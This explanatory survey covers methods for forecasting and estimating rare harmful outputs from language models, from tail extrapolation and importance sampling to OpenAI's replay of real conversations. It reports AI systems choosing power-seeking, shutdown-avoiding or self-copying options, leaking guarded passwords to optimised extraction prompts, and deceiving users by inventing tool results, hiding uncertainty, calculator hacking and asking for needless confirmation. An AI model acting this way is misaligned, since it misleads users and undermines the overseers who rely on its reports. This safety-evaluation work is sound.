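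*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a related success with 309 harmful requests, each written in 25 ways. Measurements on a random 30% of these 7,725 prompts reliably predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a prompt above a given level of risk. This was easier than forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, because the 70% was only 2.3 times as large as the 30%, and a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both.

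### Misaligned choices and the red-teaming budget

Models can also behave badly when nobody is attacking them. Companies that build products on a language model give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, and some system prompts might make the model more inclined to seek power. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under these prompts, the same model answered two-option questions in which one option was misaligned. The questions tested whether it would seek power, avoid shutdown, or copy its own weights or important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency offers the model a choice between analysing data for existing policies and creating new ones, which is the power-seeking option.

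Here the elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. The advantage was smaller on the questions where a warning would be most useful, those for which no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 0.5. On these, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal model. When answers were combined ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does in open-ended work.

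The forecast can also help testers plan an adversarial search. With a fixed budget, a tester can have a cheap model write many attack prompts or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming a Sonnet prompt costs 10 to 100 times as much. They took 100 to 1,000 prompts from each and forecast which model would produce the most dangerous prompt for the same money. In one case, Sonnet's prompts were more dangerous and their danger rose faster as their number grew, but the forecast was correct that ten times as many Haiku prompts would include a more dangerous one.

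Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' best results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. It therefore helps modestly when the models are close and more when the gap is large, which is when the choice matters more.

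### How far the line can reach

Jones and colleagues used deployment sets small enough to measure so that they could check their forecasts. Real deployments are far larger. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and the longest in the experiments covered about three. They expect the line to extend smoothly to that scale but have not tested it.

Forecasting this far beyond the test set can magnify a small error in the test results. In the worked example, if the 1-in-1,000 prompt had an elicitation probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.04 instead of 0.13. If the probability were 0.02, the forecast would be 0.29. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two makes it steadier, but the forecast still depends heavily on which prompts are in the test set. When the researchers averaged their behaviour-frequency forecasts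 over many test sets, the average error fell from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.4.

The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small beta test. But attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, which none of the simulated attackers in the experiments did. A developer that keeps measuring elicitation probabilities after release can refit the line as new kinds of prompts arrive and forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk.

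### Why the forecast usually leans high

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies the sources of the forecast's error, including one that would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as the level that one prompt in 1,001 reaches. The true rarity of that score varies between test sets, with a geometric mean of about 1 in 1,800. The average rarity of the tenth-highest score is much closer to the assumed value. The fitted line is therefore too steep on average, and the forecast tends to be too high. With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the sizes in one of the paper's experiments, the average forecast on a straight tail equals the worst score expected from about 2.7 times as many deployment prompts.

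Jones and colleagues' results also suggest that forecasts tend to overestimate Q(n), the level that one prompt in n exceeds. The worst of n prompts would be above Q(n) 63% of the time, so even a developer who knew Q(n) exactly and used it as the forecast would be too low in 63% of cases. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in only 34%.

Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but the size of the overestimate depends on the model's tail and on how many scores the tester fits, so developers can't rely on it as a safety margin. They can add a margin by forecasting for more prompts than they expect. A developer who expects 100,000 prompts could use the level that one prompt in two million exceeds. If the fitted line is right, there is a 95% chance that the worst of the 100,000 prompts will stay below that level. In the worked example, using this level raises the forecast from 0.13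 to 0.30.

The tail may also curve. A straight line overestimates the worst score if scores rise more and more slowly as prompts get rarer, and underestimates it if they rise faster and faster.

### When a dangerous group is missing

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The prediction would fail if the temperature changed abruptly below the deepest measurement. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can fail in the same way when a rare, dangerous group of prompts is missing from the test set.

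Suppose that ordinary prompts follow the line in the worked example, but one prompt in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that works 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt. In that case, the tester fits the line to ordinary prompts only and forecasts a worst-query risk of 0.13. A deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain about five that use the trick, so the true risk is 0.9. The test results would not reveal the problem, because the ten highest scores would lie close to a straight line.

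Schwarzer and Niekum also found serious underestimates with real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

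These underestimates contrast with the results for dangerous substances, where the forecast was usually too high. Part of the reason may be that Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a substance with one model and one set of instructions, so a small test set was likely to resemble the rest, while real users are more varied. But the WildChat result covers only the first word of replies to prompts from one collection, so it doesn't show that the forecast is always too low in real use.

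### Training a model to fail predictably

If ordinary prompts carry little information about a rare group, a forecast based only on ordinary prompts can't predict how the model will respond to that group. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its worst scores fall on the line used for forecasting. They prefer this to importance sampling because importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which could be dangerous if they are severe.

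At each step of training, they split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set. They fit the line to the highest test scores, extend it, and compare it with the highest scores in the deployment set. Training then reduces

Σ wⱼ × (forecast score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²,

where rank 1 is the highest deployment score and the sum covers the scores beyond the reach of the test set. The weights wⱼ make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. The split changes at every step, since otherwise the model can learn to raise the scores of particular test prompts instead of improving the forecast in general. Another term in the training objective discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

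The first of two main experiments was a password game with the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it, and each user prompt was an attempt to extract it. About 0.3% of the user prompts had endings that an algorithm had optimised to make the model reveal the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 almost always contained at least one.

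In the second, a simulated agent crossed a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The risk score was the gap between the agent's expected return and the best possible return. The researchers used 96 layouts to forecast the worst score among 1,920.

They compared their method with training that simply lowers the risk scores or, in the grid, raises the agent's return. They also tried calibration, which leaves the model unchanged and corrects the forecast using past errors.

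| Method | Reduction in squared forecast error, password game | Reduction in squared forecast error, grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for a better forecast | 60 times | 14 times |
| Training for a better forecast, then calibration | 75 times | 52 times |
| Training directly for lower risk or higher return | Less than 6 times | 15 times |
| Training directly for lower risk or higher return, then calibration | Less than 6 times | 26 times |
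| Calibration alone | Less than 6 times | 6 times |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error about one-eighth as large. In the grid, the new training beat ordinary training only after calibration.

The researchers tested the method on passwords and layouts they had kept out of training, but the attacks and traps were of the same kinds as in training. A developer can therefore use it to account for a dangerous group that it already has examples of, even if each new test set is too small to include any. A group that nobody has thought of would be missing from the training data too. The method also requires scoring deployment-sized sets during training, so Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small test sets.

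They also developed a version that changes the model as little as possible. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts kept out of training and reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2.

### A predictable tail and a safe one

Training can make the forecast more accurate while making the model more dangerous. It can close the gap between the worst scores and the line by lowering those scores, or by making other prompts more dangerous until the line rises to reach the scores. In one run of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum removed their safeguard against the second outcome and kept the same split throughout. The squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

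The safeguard blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. With the safeguard, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with training aimed only at lowering risk. Scores can still rise indirectly, because all the prompts share one model and lowering one prompt's score can raise another's. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore measured the risk as well as the forecast error in every experiment.

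A model can also become safer without becoming more predictable. Suppose that safety training in the earlier example cuts the unusual trick's success rate from 90% to 20%, and the forecast from ordinary prompts falls from 13% to 1%. The model is much safer, but the forecast is now 20 times too low instead of seven. A developer who relied on it might release a model they would have held back had they known the true rate. A more accurate forecast would help the developer decide, even if the risk stayed at 20%.

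Training on a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password game's score covers only the first word of the reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger, 4-billion-parameter model by sampling 8,064 longer replies before training and 8,064 after. Before training, the model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word. After training, it leaked the password in none of them.

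## Language model failures too rare to sample: estimating the rate with fewer runs

Forecasts across prompts start from the elicitation probability of each test prompt, which takes many samples to measure when it is low. If a prompt draws a harmful answer once in a million samples on average, a tester who samples 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of seeing no harmful ones. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about three million samples. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 harmful answers, or about 100 million samples.

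Testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 answers per request were sampled at random. The share rose from 1.6% to 64% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

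An automated judge classified answers as harmful or safe, and its false alarms matter more as failures get rarer. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe answers, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model were perfectly safe. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge's false alarm rate was much lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

### A first test on single words

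Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made the first formal comparison of methods for estimating such small probabilities in language models. Their models always output the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so only the input is random. They drew inputs at random from eight distributions, such as strings of common English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model outputting a particular token next.

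The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers. Each model was run on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to measure the true probabilities of its output tokens. The estimation methods were then tested on 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually miss the chosen token.

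Two of the methods used importance sampling. Their proposal distribution gave each input x a probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(s(x)/T),

where p(x) is its original probability, s(x) measures how strongly it pushes the model towards the target token, and T controls how far the proposal departs from the original. One version added up a separate contribution from each token in the input. It did better on the smaller models. The other used the model's actual score for the target and explored inputs by replacing one token at a time. It did better on the larger models, probably because they respond more to combinations of tokens.

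The other two methods recorded the model's internal activity or scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from them, without searching for inputs that produced the target. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation. The better of the two methods split each record of internal activity into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the target token, and it is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

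Both importance sampling methods beat the recombination method, which beat the bell curve method. The bell curve method was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, is still more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if it finds failures. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but we can easily estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. An estimate that requires no search might also help developers train a model against failures that nobody has found.

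A developer could filter out a single worrying token, but harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens, and deployed models generate text partly at random. Most methods published in 2026 therefore estimate how often a model gives a certain kind of full answer to a fixed prompt.

### Sampling from a less safe version

Testers can also apply importance sampling to a model's answers by sampling from a variant of the model that gives harmful answers more often, as in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They weight each harmful answer x by P(x) ÷ Q(x), where P(x) is the probability that the original model gives x and Q(x) is the probability that the variant does.

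Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million samples, the variant gives one once in ten, and each harmful answer is 100,000 times as likely from the variant as from the original. Among 1,000 answers from the variant, about 100 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.00001. The estimated rate for the original is 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million.

In practice the weights vary much more, because each is the product of one ratio per word. If the variant makes each word of a 200-word answer 5% more likely than the original does, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A variant that fails more often is therefore not always better, since it may also write very differently from the original.

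The researchers kept the variant close to the original model by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by letting the original finish an answer that the variant had begun. They chose the settings on a tenth of the prompts and used them for the rest. Making the variant requires examples of the behaviour and access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use this method on a closed model.

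The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The researchers also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each fault. The advantage over plain sampling was largest for flattery, the rarer fault.

The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per prompt, which is too few to check the rarest failures. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The researchers also left out prompts that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, which are the ones where testers most need another method. One of their estimates was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

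Estimates that need fewer runs made it possible to measure how much the wording of a request matters. Another model reworded the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Plain sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the versions with the highest estimated probabilities. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

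### Building the proposal in steps

A proposal can produce many failures and still miss most of the ways in which the original model fails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates these two aspects of a proposal. Let r be the share of the proposal's answers that show the failure. Let D measure how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of different failing answers, with D = 0 if it has multiplied them all by the same factor. The number of samples needed for a standard error of 10% is then

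100 × ((1 − r) + D) ÷ r.

If half the answers fail, the tester needs 100 samples when D is 0 and 1,900 when D is 9. Plain sampling would need a billion samples for a failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million.

Iterative unalignment starts with a copy of the model and trains it in steps. At each step, the copy generates a batch of answers, and training makes the target event more likely while penalising departures from the original model's word probabilities. The method strengthens the penalty when the weights of the answers in a batch become too uneven and weakens it when they are more even than necessary. If the penalty is too weak, the copy produces the event in only a few easy ways, and the estimate is far too low.

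Training requires a guiding score that rises as the failure becomes more likely, but it doesn't require examples of the failure. If the failure is an agent deleting important data, the score might be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. A score that is too broad only wastes samples, but one that is too narrow causes training to miss some ways of failing, and the penalty cannot recover them.

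The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most were harmless, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the model's text. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method, including its training, used on average more than 800 times less computation than plain sampling.

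The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples each were within a factor of about 16, on average, of the true rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to tell two fairly similar models apart. The same reduction in runs has not yet been shown for harmful answers, where it is much harder to design a guiding score or to know the true rate.

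### Spending more effort on promising answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the original model. The model generates many answers in parallel and pauses at set points. At each pause, the method sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies answers in the small groups and drops some from the large ones. It then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

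Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look like they might turn harmful. The method replaces these two with 50 copies in total and cuts the other 98 to 50. Each copy now has a weight of 0.02 ÷ 50 = 0.0004, and each of the other answers has a weight of 0.98 ÷ 50 = 0.0196. If five of the copies end up harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

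The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise. In one test, a small model trained on children's stories continued a story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The best grouping used the model's internal activity early on and a toxicity score later, and needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout needed 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling, and random grouping needed 5.6 times as many.

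Liu and colleagues also ran the method that samples from a less safe variant. Its estimates were further from the reference value on average, and judging by the spread of its results, it needed about 1.6 times as many samples as plain sampling. The test used only one story prompt and a rival's implementation, but it shows that the saving of 10 to 20 times doesn't carry over to every task.

They also compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and the weighted ensemble was again closest to the reference values. But the failures had probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%. A plain run of the same size would have produced about 3 to 39 failures, so the comparison is weak evidence about rare failures.

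A clearer advantage is that testers can reuse the samples if they change what counts as a failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the estimates from the best groupings stayed within about 3% of the reference. The estimates from the less safe variant, which they had tuned to the original threshold, were up to 58% too low. Developers often revise their definitions of harm, so reusing samples could save them a lot of repeated testing.

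### Editing whole answers

Researchers in physics and chemistry use transition path sampling to study rare changes in molecules. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to text. The method starts with a complete answer, cuts it at a random point, and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours answers with unusual scores.

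Over many edits, the answers follow a distribution in which answer x has a probability proportional to

P(x) × e^(−λφ(x)),

where φ(x) is the score and λ sets the direction and strength of the bias. With λ = 0, this is the original model. Dorman and colleagues run the process at several values of λ and combine the results into one set of weighted samples. Neighbouring values produce overlapping sets of answers, which connect ordinary answers to very unusual ones.

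They studied another model, with about 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They estimated how often it wrote stories that were very hard to read or to which it assigned extremely high or low probability. Readability and probability scores vary smoothly, so the method can move gradually towards the extremes. A failure such as deleting a database has no such scale unless testers devise one.

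Successive answers also share most of their text, so the process can stay among similar answers for a long time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports that, on the paper's own test events, this method found no examples of any event rarer than about 1 in 100,000. The paper proposes a competing method, but the failure is plausible for events that a model can reach only through a few very different texts.

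### Blending two models and extending the trend

Logit path extrapolation also uses a less safe variant, but it doesn't weight the answers. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The method blends the scores of the two models:

α × original score + (1 − α) × variant score.

The blend is the less safe variant at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. Testers measure the failure rate at several blends where failures are fairly common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend the line to α = 1. For example, rates of 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8 would give an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the original.

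Researchers tested the method on harmful requests that the model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. They used it to predict which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Plain sampling needed up to 30 times as many runs to distinguish these requests from the rest equally well. This comparison measures only how well the method ranks requests, and the ranking can be correct even if every estimated rate is ten times too high.

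The method also beat importance sampling in that test, but the importance sampling drew directly from the less safe variant, without the adjustments that keep a proposal distribution close to the original model.

No theory guarantees that the line stays straight. The estimate can also go wrong if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million samples and another kind once in 100,000, but the variant gives only the first kind. In the blends, the first kind becomes rarer as α rises, and extending the line gives an estimate of about one in a million, when the true total is 11 in a million.

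### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

When failures come from unusual inputs rather than unlucky word choices, testers can change the mix of inputs without changing the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for school maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They took nine word problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. They counted a version as a failure if most of the model's repeated answers were wrong, which filters out occasional slips.

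The failures were concentrated on very few values. In one problem about sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came when the ratio had a 1 for cups of water. The model would then convert cups to teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for. In another problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In a third, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

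Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values automatically. The method starts with all values equally likely, runs the model, and makes the values that appeared in failures more likely in the next round. After several rounds, they mixed the resulting distribution with some of the original distribution to limit the weights, and used the mixture for importance sampling.

For Gemini on one problem, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. Other reductions were much smaller. For Qwen on another problem, it needed 3.7 times fewer runs with 4 answers per majority vote and 16.4 times fewer with 16, because votes over more answers left more of the consistent failures and fewer of the random ones.

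The estimates were precise enough to distinguish models that would score the same on ordinary benchmarks. On one problem, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen on 0.061%. Users would see these rates only if they asked all versions equally often.

Despite the title, the measured failure rates were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure. The cross-entropy method can't improve its sampling until it produces a failure. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a first round of 1,000 problems would contain no failures 99% of the time. The method also adjusts each value separately, so it is less suited to failures that need a particular combination of values.

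### Comparing the methods

The reported savings can't be directly compared. Some are measured in samples, one is measured in total computation, and the 30-fold saving is for sorting prompts into two groups. The savings also depend on how rare the failure is. To estimate a failure rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate, plain sampling needs about a million samples if the rate is 1 in 10,000 and a billion if it is 1 in 10 million. A method that needed 50,000 samples in both cases would use 20 times fewer samples in the first and 20,000 times fewer in the second.

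| Method | Unbiased? | What it needs besides samples | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs | Yes | Access to the model's internals and the exact probability of each input | The search finds only some of the inputs that cause failures, or none |
| Activation extrapolation | No | Records of internal activity | The parts it treats as independent are related |
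| Sampling from a less safe variant | Yes | The model's weights and examples of the behaviour | The variant rarely fails in the ways the original does |
| Iterative unalignment | Yes | The model's weights, training and a guiding score | The guiding score leaves out some ways of failing |
| Weighted ensemble | Yes | A way to group unfinished answers | The grouping drops the answers that would have failed |
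| Transition path sampling | Only as the number of edits grows | A score that varies smoothly | The edits never reach some kinds of failure |
| Logit path extrapolation | No | A less safe variant and the word scores of both models | The trend bends, or the two models fail differently |
| Cross-entropy method over inputs | Yes | A list of input values and their frequencies | Early rounds miss a cluster of failures |

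For the importance sampling methods, "yes" assumes that the proposal distribution gives some probability to every failure. Even then, the estimate from a single run can be far too low, as with the simulated agents.

### Checking an estimate without brute force

Researchers can check a method on events whose probability they can calculate another way. In the token tests of iterative unalignment, researchers let the original model write text normally until the target token appeared. At each step, they recorded the probability the model gave that token, whether or not it chose it. The sum of these probabilities over one run is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the token appears at all. If the model gives the token a probability of 2 in a billion at each of 50 steps, a single run gives an estimate of 1 in 10 million, while plain sampling would almost certainly record zero.

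These reference values had standard errors of about 1% even for the rarest tokens. The calculation works because the event is so simple that the model outputs its probability at every step. It doesn't work for events such as "this answer would help someone commit fraud". Researchers can therefore check the new methods most precisely on the events for which testers need them least.

Even researchers who know the true probabilities must decide how to score errors. If they average squared relative errors, an estimate 100 times the true value counts as 9,801, while an underestimate never counts as more than 1. Wu and Hilton used a score that penalizes underestimates more, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which testers of a real system don't have.

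*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from July 2026, replaces this with a score that needs no such adjustment. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the penalty is

∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much more the score penalizes underestimates than overestimates. The score is "proper", meaning that a method gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. The table gives the penalties when ε is a thousandth of the true probability, scaled so that rare and common events count equally.

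| Value of α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 59 |
| 2 (close to Wu and Hilton's score) | 1.4 | 6.6 | 993 |

The choice of α, which sets the relative weight of underestimates and overestimates, can change which method performs best. A newer method, tested in Wu and Hilton's setting, works on the model's internal activity. It moves in stages towards states that would produce the target token, and multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage to estimate how likely that token is. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better because it tends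 to overestimate. A developer screening for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer recombination, while one with few staff to investigate warnings might not.

Calculating any of these scores requires the true probability, so the scores can help testers choose a method but can't confirm its estimate for a new model. To check that estimate, testers can compare methods with different weaknesses and, as with the simulated agents, also run some plain samples. Suppose a method estimates that a prompt draws a harmful answer once in a million samples, but 10,000 plain samples contain two harmful answers. If the estimate were right, the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 20,000, so the estimate is almost certainly too low. But if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, ten times the estimate, the plain samples would contain no harmful answers 90% of the time, and the testers would probably miss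 the error.

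## Replaying real conversations: OpenAI's deployment simulation

A tester who can estimate how often a model fails on one prompt still has to know which prompts people will send. A new model has no users, so its developer can't sample from its operating distribution, but can sample from the conversations people had with the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of representative sampling in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026.

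### How a replay works

In deployment simulation, OpenAI draws a uniform random sample of recent user messages, each with the conversation that led up to it. It deletes the old model's reply and everything after it, and the candidate model writes a new reply. An automated audit then searches the new replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, a grader model with fixed instructions counts the replies that show it, and their share is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with it and compares the two rates.

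Each replay covers a single reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The forecast and the later check use the same graders, so a consistent grading mistake doesn't show up as a forecasting error. If the graders miss half the cases of some behaviour, the forecast and the measured rate will both be about half the true rate. Some kinds of deception are also hard to detect unless the model's written reasoning reveals its intent.

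### Four releases and twenty behaviours

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying details. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe answers about self-harm. Most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a search.

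The sample included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI's own staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and the API, through which other companies build products on the models. The measured rates therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the sample could easily have missed someone who wanted to misuse a model.

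For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. Nobody could have adjusted these to fit the outcomes, but they came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

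### Representative prompts against hard ones

OpenAI already tested each new model on what it calls Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It reports the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. Because of how they are selected, these prompts produce failures far more often than ordinary use does. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, about 330 times the rate of harassment in its real replies (0.063%).

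Williams and colleagues tested whether a model that does better on the hard prompts also does better in use. For the nine kinds of disallowed content that both methods covered, they checked whether each method correctly predicted if a behaviour would become more or less common after each of three model changes.

| Changes in the real rate | Replay correct | Hard prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
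| By a factor of 1.5 or more, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| By a factor of 1.5 or more, GPT-5.4 only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| By a smaller factor | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Three of the six mistakes that the hard prompts made on large changes concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change in either direction. The other three mistakes are more troubling, because the prompts did produce failures and the predictions were still wrong. For example, the failure rate on prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% with GPT-5 to 4.1% with GPT-5.1. In real use, the rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies, and the replay had predicted a fall from 26 to 14.

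The gap between 92% and 54% is uncertain because there were only 13 large changes and the same nine categories recurred at each release. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance.

The replay also estimates the real failure rate directly. To estimate it from the hard prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each category using three earlier models, relating the log of the failure rate on hard prompts to the log of the real rate. This method works badly when a model stops failing on the hard prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The replay predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

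On the registered measure of accuracy, forecasts from the replay were better than those from the hard prompts in six of nine categories. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of an average advantage this large would be about 5%. The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because the figure includes a correction made after they had seen the outcomes. With the original forecasts, made before the release, the chance was 13%.

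### The guess that nothing changes

A developer could also assume that each behaviour will be as common with the new model as with the old one. The researchers' main hypothesis was that the replay would give more accurate predictions than this assumption, but the results did not support that hypothesis.

They measured accuracy by how improbable a forecast made the observed count. If a forecast gives a behaviour the rate p, and K of N real replies show it, the loss is

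−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N.

The replay had a lower (better) loss than the no-change guess for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but a few common behaviours made its average loss slightly higher. In the table, rates are per 100,000 replies, and a positive number in the last column means that the replay did worse.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 (the no-change guess) | Replay forecast | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Difference in loss, × 10⁻⁴ |
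|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its reasoning indicates are false | 268 | 127 | 322 | +10.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | +5.7 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 | +1.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 | −1.0 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 | −9.7 |
| All 20 behaviours, total | | | | +6.5 |

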